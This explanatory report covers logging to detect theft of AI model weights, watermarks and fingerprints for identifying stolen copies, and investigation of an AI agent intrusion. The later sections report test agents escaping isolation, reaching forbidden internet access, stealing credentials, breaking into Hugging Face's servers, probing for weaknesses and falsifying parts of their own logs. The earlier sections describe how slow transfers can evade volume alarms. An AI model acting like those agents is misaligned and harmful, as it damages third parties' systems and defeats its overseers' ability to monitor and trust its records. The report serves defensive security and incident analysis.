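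A thief may also try to reproduce a model from its answers, without touching the files. Storage logs would then contain nothing unusual, so a record of the tokens going into and out of the model would matter. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, advises monitoring these tokens, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

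The developer should measure outbound traffic at the network boundary, on equipment that the servers' administrators do not control. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by nacicankaya, estimates that taps between an AI data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. The taps are meant to let outsiders verify how a data centre is used, but they would also give the owner a record that an intruder on a router could not alter. Tapping the much larger flows between machines inside the building would be harder.

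Staff laptops should not hold weights under SL2. Their records still matter, because an intruder is likely to reach the weights through one, and an insider may use one to upload files.

Finally, two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so badge and visitor logs need to be accompanied by an inventory of disks that records each one's serial number and who removed, moved or destroyed it. This inventory would matter more if large transfers between enclaves traveled on encrypted physical media, as Thiergart and colleagues want. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes linking attestation to tamper-evident cameras and door logs, so that a chip's digital record and its physical history support each other.

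### Matching the records against each other

None of these logs is very informative alone, because legitimate reads are so common. The developer can look for theft by comparing the logs, since every full read of the weights should correspond to a scheduled job, a key release and a machine that passed attestation.

Suppose a developer starts 1,000 inference servers in a day and finds 1,001 full reads of the encrypted weights and 1,001 key releases. Somebody obtained a readable copy outside the normal process, and the account and machine they used are recorded in the key log. If there are 1,001 reads but only 1,000 key releases, somebody either copied only the encrypted files or decrypted them with a key that a server had kept. If all the counts match but one server then sends 500 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, the thief probably took the weights from memory or altered an approved job.

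This works only if the developer has a reliable list of what should have happened. A research cluster where staff start experiments whenever they like will produce unexplained reads every day. RAND's SL3 therefore limits who can read the weights directly and requires several people to approve any full copy, which also leaves a record of who approved it.

### How long it takes to move two terabytes

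A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The time needed to send it is

time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 / bits per second

Copying the weights of a model with 10¹² parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes 10¹² × 2 × 8 / 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 185 days.

A thief may not need all of it. RAND notes that models still perform decently with four bits per weight, which would reduce this one to 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a subset of these might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, or 200 gigabytes here.

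| Speed | Data sent per day | Full copy (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (500 GB) | One tenth (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 108 TB | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 10.8 TB | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.08 TB | 1.9 days | 11 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 108 GB | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.9 days |
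| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 GB | 185 days | 46 days | 18.5 days |

In the cases at the top of the table, if an analyst takes ten minutes to open the alert, a four-bit copy of the weights will already be gone, so the network has to block the transfer automatically.

At low transfer rates, an alarm on daily volume may never trigger. If the threshold is 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who sends 97 gigabytes a day can finish a four-bit copy of the weights in just over five days without setting it off. Monitoring total traffic doesn't help much either. A data centre that produces a million tokens a second sends about 32 megabits of text per second, before connection overhead. A leak of 1 megabit per second would add 3%, far less than the normal difference between day and night.

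A cumulative count works better. If the alarm sounds once any unfamiliar destination has received 50 gigabytes in total, the thief sending 1 megabit per second sets it off in less than five days, after taking a tenth of the four-bit copy. A thief could avoid this alarm by sending 25 gigabytes to each of twenty addresses, so the developer also needs a running total for all unfamiliar destinations together.

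A hardware limit on outbound speed reduces the dependence on alarms. RAND's SL4 includes such a limit, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the model above, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 800 tokens a second at four bytes each, which is very little for a busy commercial service. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by processing answers inside the enclave, for instance by removing the model's reasoning before the answer leaves.

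The limits also need checking against each other. For researchers who need flexible access at SL3, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, and gives as an example a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for up to 50 accounts. But 50 such accounts could together extract 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of a 2-terabyte model. An intruder who controlled all of them could take a four-bit copy in ten months. (RAND also describes 400 kilobytes per hour as about 100 bits per second, when it is nearly 900.)

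A slow transfer lengthens the period that the logs have to cover. Suppose an intruder takes 60 days to reach the weights and 185 days to send them out. If the developer learns of the theft a year after the transfer ends and takes two weeks to save its logs, it would need logs going back 624 days to cover the whole intrusion. With only twelve months of logs, it would have lost all records of the entry and the transfer, and might find no sign that anything had been stolen.

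### The case of Linwei Ding

The best public example of such records in use involves stolen documents rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, took confidential files about the chips, machines and software in its AI data centres. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

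Ding removed more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. According to the indictment, he avoided immediate detection by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files, and uploading those from Google's network. A tool scanning for the original files would have found nothing, but Google did log transfers from its network to outside storage services.

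Google first questioned Ding in December 2023, after he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He said he had wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. At the end of the month, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Google searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads.

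The first of those dated from 21 May 2022, so the records Google needed were about 19 months old. A 90-day log would have contained only the December uploads. A twelve-month log would have lost the first seven months, and an eighteen-month log would have lost more than five weeks. Google kept its records long enough but could have used them sooner. When a company catches an employee uploading confidential files, it should immediately search that person's entire upload history.

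On several days in December 2023, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his Google office in the United States while Ding was in China, so the badge log falsely showed him at work. Google discovered this from surveillance footage, which it needed to keep for only a few weeks. Comparing the badge scans with the addresses from which Ding logged in could also have exposed the deception.

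Google's logging also helped prosecutors argue that the information was a trade secret. US law requires the owner of a trade secret to have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the indictment lists the logging of file transfers, badge use and logins among Google's measures. The espionage charges required proof that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. Logs could not prove this, so prosecutors used other evidence, including his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai.

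Ding's material was also unusually easy to recover, because the files were still in his accounts and investigators could obtain them with a search warrant. If a thief sent weights to a rented server abroad, investigators might never see the copy and would have to rely on the developer's own records to establish what was taken. Weights would be easier to protect in one respect, because even a reduced copy of a large model is big enough that it could trigger a volume alarm, which Ding's 2,000 pages were far too small to do.

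### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

By early December 2026, no leading developer appeared to have publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the weights of one of its most capable models. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the best models of its time through a leak. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared it with selected researchers, and in January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. In both cases the copy came from someone who had received it legitimately. A developer could use access logs to list the recipients, but could not tell which of them leaked the model unless each copy carried its own hidden mark.

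Two events in 2026 might be mistaken for weight theft. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so the companies did not need the weights. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in which OpenAI's models were the intruders.

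The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer without good records might also be unable to confirm a theft it suspected.

### What developers publish and what they must report

Developers say more about how they protect weights than about what they log. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it described limiting outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, requiring two people to approve access to the weights, and blocking suspicious traffic. OpenAI's 2024 account of its research systems describes requiring several people to approve access to weights, controlling outbound traffic, and monitoring to catch what these measures miss. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels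 of protection based on RAND's. None of these documents gives a retention period for records of access to weights. Developers have good reason to hide the exact settings of their alarms, but publishing a minimum retention period would do little to help a thief.

The law does not fill this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. It also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the duty would not cover a spy who only copied a model. The law's main record-keeping rule concerns published documents, and requires a developer that removes sensitive passages from them to keep the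 full version for five years.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a wider definition, which covered the theft of weights if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced much of that text with language modelled on California's, but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027. Neither state tells developers how long to keep access logs.

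The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their most capable models within five days of learning of it, and the code expressly includes the exfiltration of weights. They must then send updates and a final report, giving the start and end dates of the incident, the chain of events and the root cause. They must keep the material they gather for at least five years.

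A developer would need access logs that predate that report, but the five-year rule does not require anyone to keep them before an incident is discovered. Searchable storage also matters because, if restoring an archive takes a week, the developer will miss the first deadline or report without knowing when the theft began.

In the United States, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes going further by bringing relevant AI data centres under the federal reporting rules for critical infrastructure. This would improve on the state laws if it covered thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. The government could then warn other developers while the intruder's methods were still in use.

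### A minimum set of records

The periods below are longer than the eighteen months suggested earlier for ordinary organisations, because a stolen model stays useful and a slow theft can take months. The Cyber Safety Review Board's advice on signing keys is a good precedent because it tied retention to the life of the key. A developer should keep at least the latest twelve months searchable, and store all the records in a tamper-evident log that the administrators of the weight servers cannot access.

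| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads, copies and deletions of weight files and checkpoints, with byte counts | Three years after the model's retirement | A stolen copy may surface long after the theft, and this record lists the accounts and machines it could have come from |
| Key releases and attestation results | Three years after the model's retirement | They show which machine received a readable copy and what software it was running |
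| Sign-ins and administrator sessions, with commands, on every system that can reach the weights | Three years | They show how the intruder got in, and would cover the 624-day example with 15 months to spare |
| Individual outbound connections from those systems | Two years | They give the destination, and would cover the whole 185-day transfer in the same example |
| Daily outbound totals for each server and destination | Three years after the model's retirement | Under a strict speed limit a theft could last for years, and the totals take little space |
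| Uploads and attached drives on staff machines | Two years | Ding's first upload was 19 months old when Google searched for it |
| Badge use, visitors and movements of disks | Three years | A thief may carry the weights out, leaving no network record |
| Video of entrances and server rooms | 90 days, or longer if an alert concerns it | It exposes borrowed badges, but it is bulky and intrusive |

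Storing the most important of these records costs little. If a developer divides its weights into 400 files and loads them 1,000 times a day, it would generate 400,000 log entries, or about 400 megabytes a day at a kilobyte each. Five years of entries would take up 730 gigabytes and cost less than $4 a month to store at the archive price used earlier, $5 per terabyte per month. The main expense is routing every read through systems that log it, which the developer has to do before the theft.

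## Marks in model weights that identify a stolen copy

If a suspected stolen model appears online or behind someone else's service, investigators can examine it to check whether it is the developer's, and sometimes to work out which of the developer's copies the thief took. A file hash is unlikely to match, because the thief will probably have compressed or retrained the model. Researchers have developed tests that still work after such changes.

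| Evidence | What it is | When the developer must act | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | A property the model already has, such as a pattern in its weights or answers | At any time, if it still has the original | The suspect model derives from the developer's |
| Watermark | A mark the developer adds to the weights | Before the theft | The suspect model derives from the developer's |
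| Per-copy mark | A different watermark for each place that holds the weights | When it makes each copy | Which copy the suspect model derives from |

Researchers use these words inconsistently, and many also call an added mark a fingerprint.

### Fingerprints and false accusations

A developer that did not watermark its model before release can still fingerprint it once it is in circulation, according to *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025). The paper's method calculates numbers from the model's weights, and these numbers stay the same even if a thief reorders the weights in a way that doesn't affect the model's answers.

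Fingerprints work much better when the investigator can look inside the suspect model. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on models that had been retrained, merged with others, compressed or given different instructions. Each method's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated models. Three methods that examine a model's internals mostly caught about 90% of the derived models, though one caught only 49% of those derived from Qwen2.5-7B. Earlier methods that only send queries caught between 33% and 76%. The paper's own query-only method caught between 54% and 100%, depending on the original model.

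An error rate of 3% is high for an accusation of theft, since a developer that tested 1,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about 30. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a more careful test, which calculates a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close if the two models had been trained independently. As a check, the researchers trained two models on the same data, but with different random starting weights and in a different order, and the test correctly treated them as independent. A developer using such a test can require a p-value of one in a million or lower before accusing anyone.

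A dishonest developer can also falsely accuse a competitor of theft. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes an attack in which the developer creates a fingerprint broad enough to match other people's models, registers it with a trusted third party, and later makes the accusation. This attack on three existing fingerprinting methods made independently trained models look about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer. The registration timestamp gives no protection because it is genuine.

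Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in HuRef, one of the methods that caught about 90% of derived models in the comparison above. An accuser who chooses the test inputs can make unrelated models look related. Good results against ordinary modifications are therefore not enough for a legal dispute. A neutral examiner should choose the inputs and run the same test on several models known to be unrelated.

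### A watermark that records a time and a place

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) designed a watermark specifically for investigating thefts. Their main finding is that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards can compress the weights about 16-fold with little loss of quality. The best evidence comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. At that ratio, the 2-terabyte model discussed earlier would shrink to 125 gigabytes, which supports RAND's advice to assume a tenth of the original size or less.

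The watermark hides a 128-bit message in the weights of one layer. The message gives the exact time and the origin of the copy, such as the data centre or server. The developer inserts it in four steps:

1. Add check bits to the message with an error-correcting code, so that a decoder can recover it even if it misreads some bits. With padding, the message grows to 640 bits.
2. Choose R weights at random, and give each of the 640 bits its own random pattern of plus and minus signs across those weights.
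3. For each bit that is 1, add its pattern to the weights, multiplied by a small amount γ. For each 0, subtract it.
4. Estimate the direction in which further training would push these weights, using one batch of text, and remove that direction from the mark so that training interferes with it less.

Before the last step, the change to weight number j is

Δw(j) = γ × Σ b(k) × S(k, j), summed over all the bits k

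Here b(k) is +1 or −1 depending on the bit, and S(k, j) is the sign that pattern k gives to weight j. To read bit k from a suspect model, the developer calculates

r(k) = Σ W(j) × S(k, j) / (γ × R), summed over the chosen weights j

A positive result means 1 and a negative result means 0.

Suppose a developer stores one bit in four weights, 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and −0.20, using the pattern + − − + and γ = 0.05. Multiplying each original weight by its sign in the pattern and adding the results gives zero. To store a 1, the developer moves each weight by 0.05 in the direction of its sign in the pattern, which gives 0.35, −0.15, 0.15 and −0.15 and raises the sum to 0.20. If later training moves the weights by 0.02, 0.01, −0.03 and −0.02, the sum becomes 0.22, because movements unrelated to the pattern mostly cancel out.

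The original weights rarely add up to exactly zero, so a real mark needs many more weights. The mark's contribution to the sum grows in proportion to R, the number of weights chosen, while the original weights' contribution typically grows only with the square root of R. Brown and colleagues set the mark's strength, γ, to 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. This makes the signal for each bit about six times the typical noise from the original weights. If R were a million, the 640 patterns together would typically move each chosen weight by about 15% of σ.

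Inserting the mark takes 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip once the weights and data are loaded, so a developer could create a new mark every time a server starts.

The paper gives no false-positive rate, but in theory it should be tiny. If an unmarked model produced a random 128-bit message, the probability of it matching any of a million messages the developer had issued would be about 3 in 10³³. This assumes that the developer fixed the patterns in advance, because someone who chooses them after seeing a model can pick patterns that make its weights decode to any message. The developer should therefore put a hash of the patterns and the message in its tamper-evident log, or give one to a third party, before a marked copy goes into use.

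### How well marks survive retraining and compression

After Brown and colleagues retrained the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, the decoder misread fewer than 3% of the bits and still recovered the whole message. This is a small amount of retraining compared with the paper's compression experiments, where repairing the 1.5-billion-parameter model took a billion tokens, about 800 times as many. The margin for error may also be thin, because the error-correcting code is guaranteed to fix only seven wrong bits out of 511, or 1.4%. At an error rate near 3%, the decoder would also need to use the padding bits, whose values the developer already knows.

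The experiments did not include compressing the marked weights or deliberately trying to remove the mark. According to the paper, a thief is likely to compress the weights.

Other watermarks have held up fairly well in tests of ordinary compression, which cuts the usual 16 bits per weight to eight or four. The four marks in *LineageMark* (2026) survived intact at eight bits, and more than 90% of each was still readable at four. After random deletion of 60% of the weights, at least 84% of each mark was still readable. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports complete detection at eight and four bits, except for one small model at four bits, where detection fell to 84%.

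Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, recovered every mark from weights compressed to two bits each with two common methods, and to three bits each with another. None of these results covers a thief who compresses the weights 16-fold, to about one bit each, and then retrains the model, so a developer should test its own marks against that combination before relying on them.

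### What a per-copy mark proves

Suppose the developer from the earlier example starts 1,000 inference servers a day and gives each one a separately marked copy. Fourteen months after the model's release, someone posts the weights online. The access log contains about 425,000 legitimate reads, any of which could have supplied the copy. The decoder recovers a message that identifies server 212 in the Frankfurt data centre and the time 03:10 on 9 March.

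Investigators can now check that server's records, which show that it replaced its copy the next morning, so the thief must have taken the weights within about a day. Three administrators' accounts logged in during that time, and one of them, belonging to an engineer named Okafor, sent 125 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. The mark has narrowed the search from 425,000 reads to one server and one day, but it cannot show whether Okafor took the weights or an intruder used her password. To find out, investigators need the sign-in records and the commands from her session. If the developer deleted those after a year, it probably won't be able to determine who took the weights.

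The message gives the time the developer made the copy, not the time the thief took it. If server 212 had kept the same copy for six months, investigators would have six months of sessions to check. A copy of a copy also carries the same mark, so if an engineer had copied the weights from server 212 to a test machine and the thief had taken them from there, the message would still identify server 212. The developer therefore needs to add a new mark at every transfer and record which machine received it.

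If only the copies on inference servers are marked, a thief who breaks into the central store or the training cluster will get unmarked weights. Each stored file and checkpoint therefore needs its own mark too. A server's copy could then carry both the store's mark and its own, since *LineageMark* kept four marks in one model. The people who run the weight servers should not have access to the secret patterns, because they could use them to forge another server's mark and send investigators to the wrong server.

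### Marks for customers' copies

Per-copy marks are also useful when a developer gives its weights to customers. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that a customer's employee leaked a copy of a Mistral model in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive described the copy as watermarked but did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. If every customer had received the same mark, it could have confirmed only that the model was Mistral's.

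The scheme by Liu and colleagues puts a different mark in each customer's copy of a model. It applies to models made up of "experts", where a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The developer trains a set of small changes to the weights once, then adds a different combination to each copy. When the developer enters a secret phrase, the marked copy uses particular experts, and the sequence of experts over several phrases gives the customer's code. The initial training took 1.3 to 2.1 hours on one chip for the two models the researchers timed, and each new copy took a few seconds at most. With access to the weights, they identified every copy correctly among as many as 10,000 customers.

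Customers who conspire can average their copies to blur the marks. With 10,000 customers and the standard code of 16 positions with four possible symbols each, the researchers could identify every member of conspiring groups of up to five. A code of 12 positions with 16 possible symbols each raised the limit to 20. The marks also reduced accuracy on four standard tests by about 3% on average, which a developer competing for first place may not accept. Luan et al. (2025) avoid this loss of accuracy by putting each copy's weights in a different order that leaves its answers unchanged, and they use an error-correcting code to make the order harder to erase.

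### When there is no copy to test

The developer needs the stolen copy's weights to read the watermark from Brown and colleagues. If the thief sells the model's answers without publishing the weights, the developer needs either a mark it can detect through queries or a court order for the weights.

Queries can identify a stolen copy if its operator does not interfere. Liu and colleagues recovered the full code from 234 of 240 marked copies using only the text of the answers to 128 queries per copy, with no false positives on unmarked models. But whoever runs a stolen model controls its inputs and outputs. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten earlier query-based schemes against a hostile operator who kept the model useful for ordinary customers. Between 94% and 100% of the identifying queries failed for nine of the schemes,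 and 65% failed for the tenth. The lack of a match therefore does not show that a model is unrelated.

Marks in weights cannot identify a model distilled from the original, because the distilled model has its own weights. They also don't help if a foreign intelligence service runs the stolen weights on its own isolated computers, where the developer can neither query nor inspect the model. Unless an informant or another intelligence service obtains a copy, the developer will have only its own logs to investigate.

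## Tracing AI agents and users through a developer's logs

A developer may also need its logs to investigate an intrusion that its own model carried out. A customer may have directed the model to do it, or the model may have been working as an agent (a model that runs commands and other tools by itself) and gone beyond its task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Both companies published long accounts of the evidence.

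### Who noticed the intrusion, and when

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exploited flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

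| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using the improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response were unaware of the board's significance |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
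| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems | The package service had failed under heavy agent traffic | Responders found an unauthorised administrator and rebuilt the service; tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Several security signals that an AI system had linked | Hugging Face cut off the agents and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

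OpenAI therefore had records of the agents' misbehaviour about six weeks before the break-in, but the people who held them did not combine them. Its responders did preserve the package service's storage on 5 July, which was fortunate because the rebuild cleared the message board.

Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. This activity had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI discovered its part in the intrusion seven days after the last known agent action against Hugging Face, and might have taken much longer if other agents had not triggered the alert.

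### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous agent system but said the company did not know which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after finding that the intruder had taken them. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service.

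The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since two intruders can steal the same password. The storage account was stronger evidence, because the agents had used it against both companies. The network name pointed to OpenAI. Hugging Face may have had that name in its records when it published its disclosure, but neither company has said when Hugging Face first noticed the name or understood what it was.

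Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from an outside test machine that the attacking AI agents had used as a base. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from this machine and matched them to logs from its servers and programming interface. Its report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, and is quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a customer of the cloud company Modal had left the machine open for anyone on the internet to run code on. Investigators were lucky to get access to it, as they were with the rented server in the Storm-0558 case.

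The two companies' timelines differ slightly. Hugging Face's begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI says its agents first ran code on a Modal customer's machine at 08:30. Hugging Face also lists submissions to a test hosted on the machine, which may explain the earlier entries.

The agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the commands with commercial AI models, but the models' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Hugging Face sensibly advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before an incident. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen credentials from leaving the organisation.

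### Which model did what

OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an experimental model that only a few of its staff used. It attributes a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it sells a version of that model to the public. Agents running the experimental model found the exposed credentials and carried out the main break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the attacks on a different server and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

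Hugging Face would have struggled to make this distinction from its own logs, because agents running the two models shared methods and stolen credentials on the message board. OpenAI had a transcript of each agent's run, including its actions and written reasoning (the notes a model produces before it acts).

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), examined these transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They searched for agents that had used the main message board and obtained 1,074 transcripts from the experimental model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. They then looked for the action that had written each of 100 random messages from the board, and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. Only about 700 of these agents joined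 the attack on Hugging Face.

The division between the models still depends on OpenAI having labelled its transcripts correctly. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the experimental model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident (OpenAI, 2026). This preserves the model as evidence but prevents outsiders from testing whether it would behave the same way again.

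The transcripts also gave only approximate times for the start and end of each run and none for individual actions, so the researchers estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. About 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the falsification it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing whether they concern the same copies of the logs. Either way, a developer should record an agent's actions from outside the machine the agent controls and send the records to tamper-evident storage.

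The written reasoning was most useful for establishing motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. But many agents already had the answer to their task and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained it, so Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Either motive would have produced much the same entries in Hugging Face's logs. But reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, and there was so much that the researchers relied on AI agents to read most of it, which they acknowledged made errors likely.

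### The May probing that came to light in September

In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). The researchers found no sign that the agents had got in, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July intrusion.

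OpenAI responded that it had disclosed the 13 May event in its August report. That report describes an agent using an exposed credential that day to look for a biology file, but the researchers said the probing went further. OpenAI has not explained the difference. One likely reason is that the May activity took place during training, while the investigation focused on the ExploitGym tests in July. An outside review commissioned by OpenAI covered only 26 June to 13 July. The agents had also used real users' credentials, so Hugging Face had less reason to notice them at the time.

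Wiedermann-Moeller made the discovery about four months after the event, so a company that keeps logs for only 90 days could no longer have checked it. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched what OpenAI's agents were known to do. One of them, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne, urged AI developers to release more data when their agents affect other people's systems.

Other outsiders found publicly available evidence. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how a start-up's founders learned that the agents had tried to use its product, then traced them to a public link-shortening service. The agents had stored pieces of code in almost a million links, each giving the address of the next. The investigators reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched what it had found in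 its own response, but it had not known about the links, which had stayed online for more than two months.

These traces make the attribution to OpenAI much more credible, because anyone could have collected them without either company's permission. They also suggest that OpenAI lacked a full list of the outside services its agents had used. Claims Journal reported that in another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI's staff realised its agents were responsible only after an outside group found the activity. A developer that keeps a searchable index of every outside address its agents contact could warn the owners of those addresses itself.

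### What an agent's record should contain

To trace an action back from a victim's server, investigators need to know which run performed it, which model was running and who was responsible for the run. The table lists the records this requires, the records OpenAI seems to have had in July and the changes it has announced.

| Record | Use | What OpenAI had | Change since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Separates the actions of different models | Transcripts sorted by model | None announced |
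| Run identifier | Groups one agent's actions and connects them to its task | A transcript for each run, but outside researchers had to trace shared messages back to runs | Tools to find and stop runs by workload, agent or test |
| Tool calls, with exact times | Show what the agent did | Most of them, with gaps and without a time for each action in the copies given to outsiders | More sensors on host machines, and standard monitoring of identities, networks and control-plane activity |
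| Credentials used | Connect the agent to entries in other systems' logs | Many agents shared one credential for the package service until early July | OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment |
| Written reasoning | Helps to establish motive | Kept, but no automated monitor read it during these tests | Monitoring of all training by trial and error and all testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
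| Person who started the run | Identifies who can explain or stop it | Not disclosed | None announced |

The shared credential was an avoidable weakness. If a thousand agents log in to a service with the same password, nobody can tell them apart in its log. OpenAI withdrew the credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but agents then found a way to leave messages without logging in at all. The agents chose the names they signed to their messages, so they could change them as easily as an intruder can change the computer name in a VPN session. A developer should give each run its own short-lived credential and have every internal service record it.

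A responder who sees an alert at night needs the name of the person who started the run to know whom to call. Investigators also need it to distinguish an agent that exceeded its instructions from an employee who told it to attack. The name would not prove that the person meant any harm, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff did.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI also says it is improving how it collects security logs, but its published plans do not give a retention period for agents' transcripts.

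OpenAI may have to keep many of these records anyway. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Attribution from customers' accounts

When a customer misuses a model, the developer has different records: the account's registration and payment details, the addresses it connected from, the times of its requests, and the prompts and answers. The prompts may reveal the target and the method, but the developer usually needs the account details or help from others to name the person or organisation behind them.

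In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

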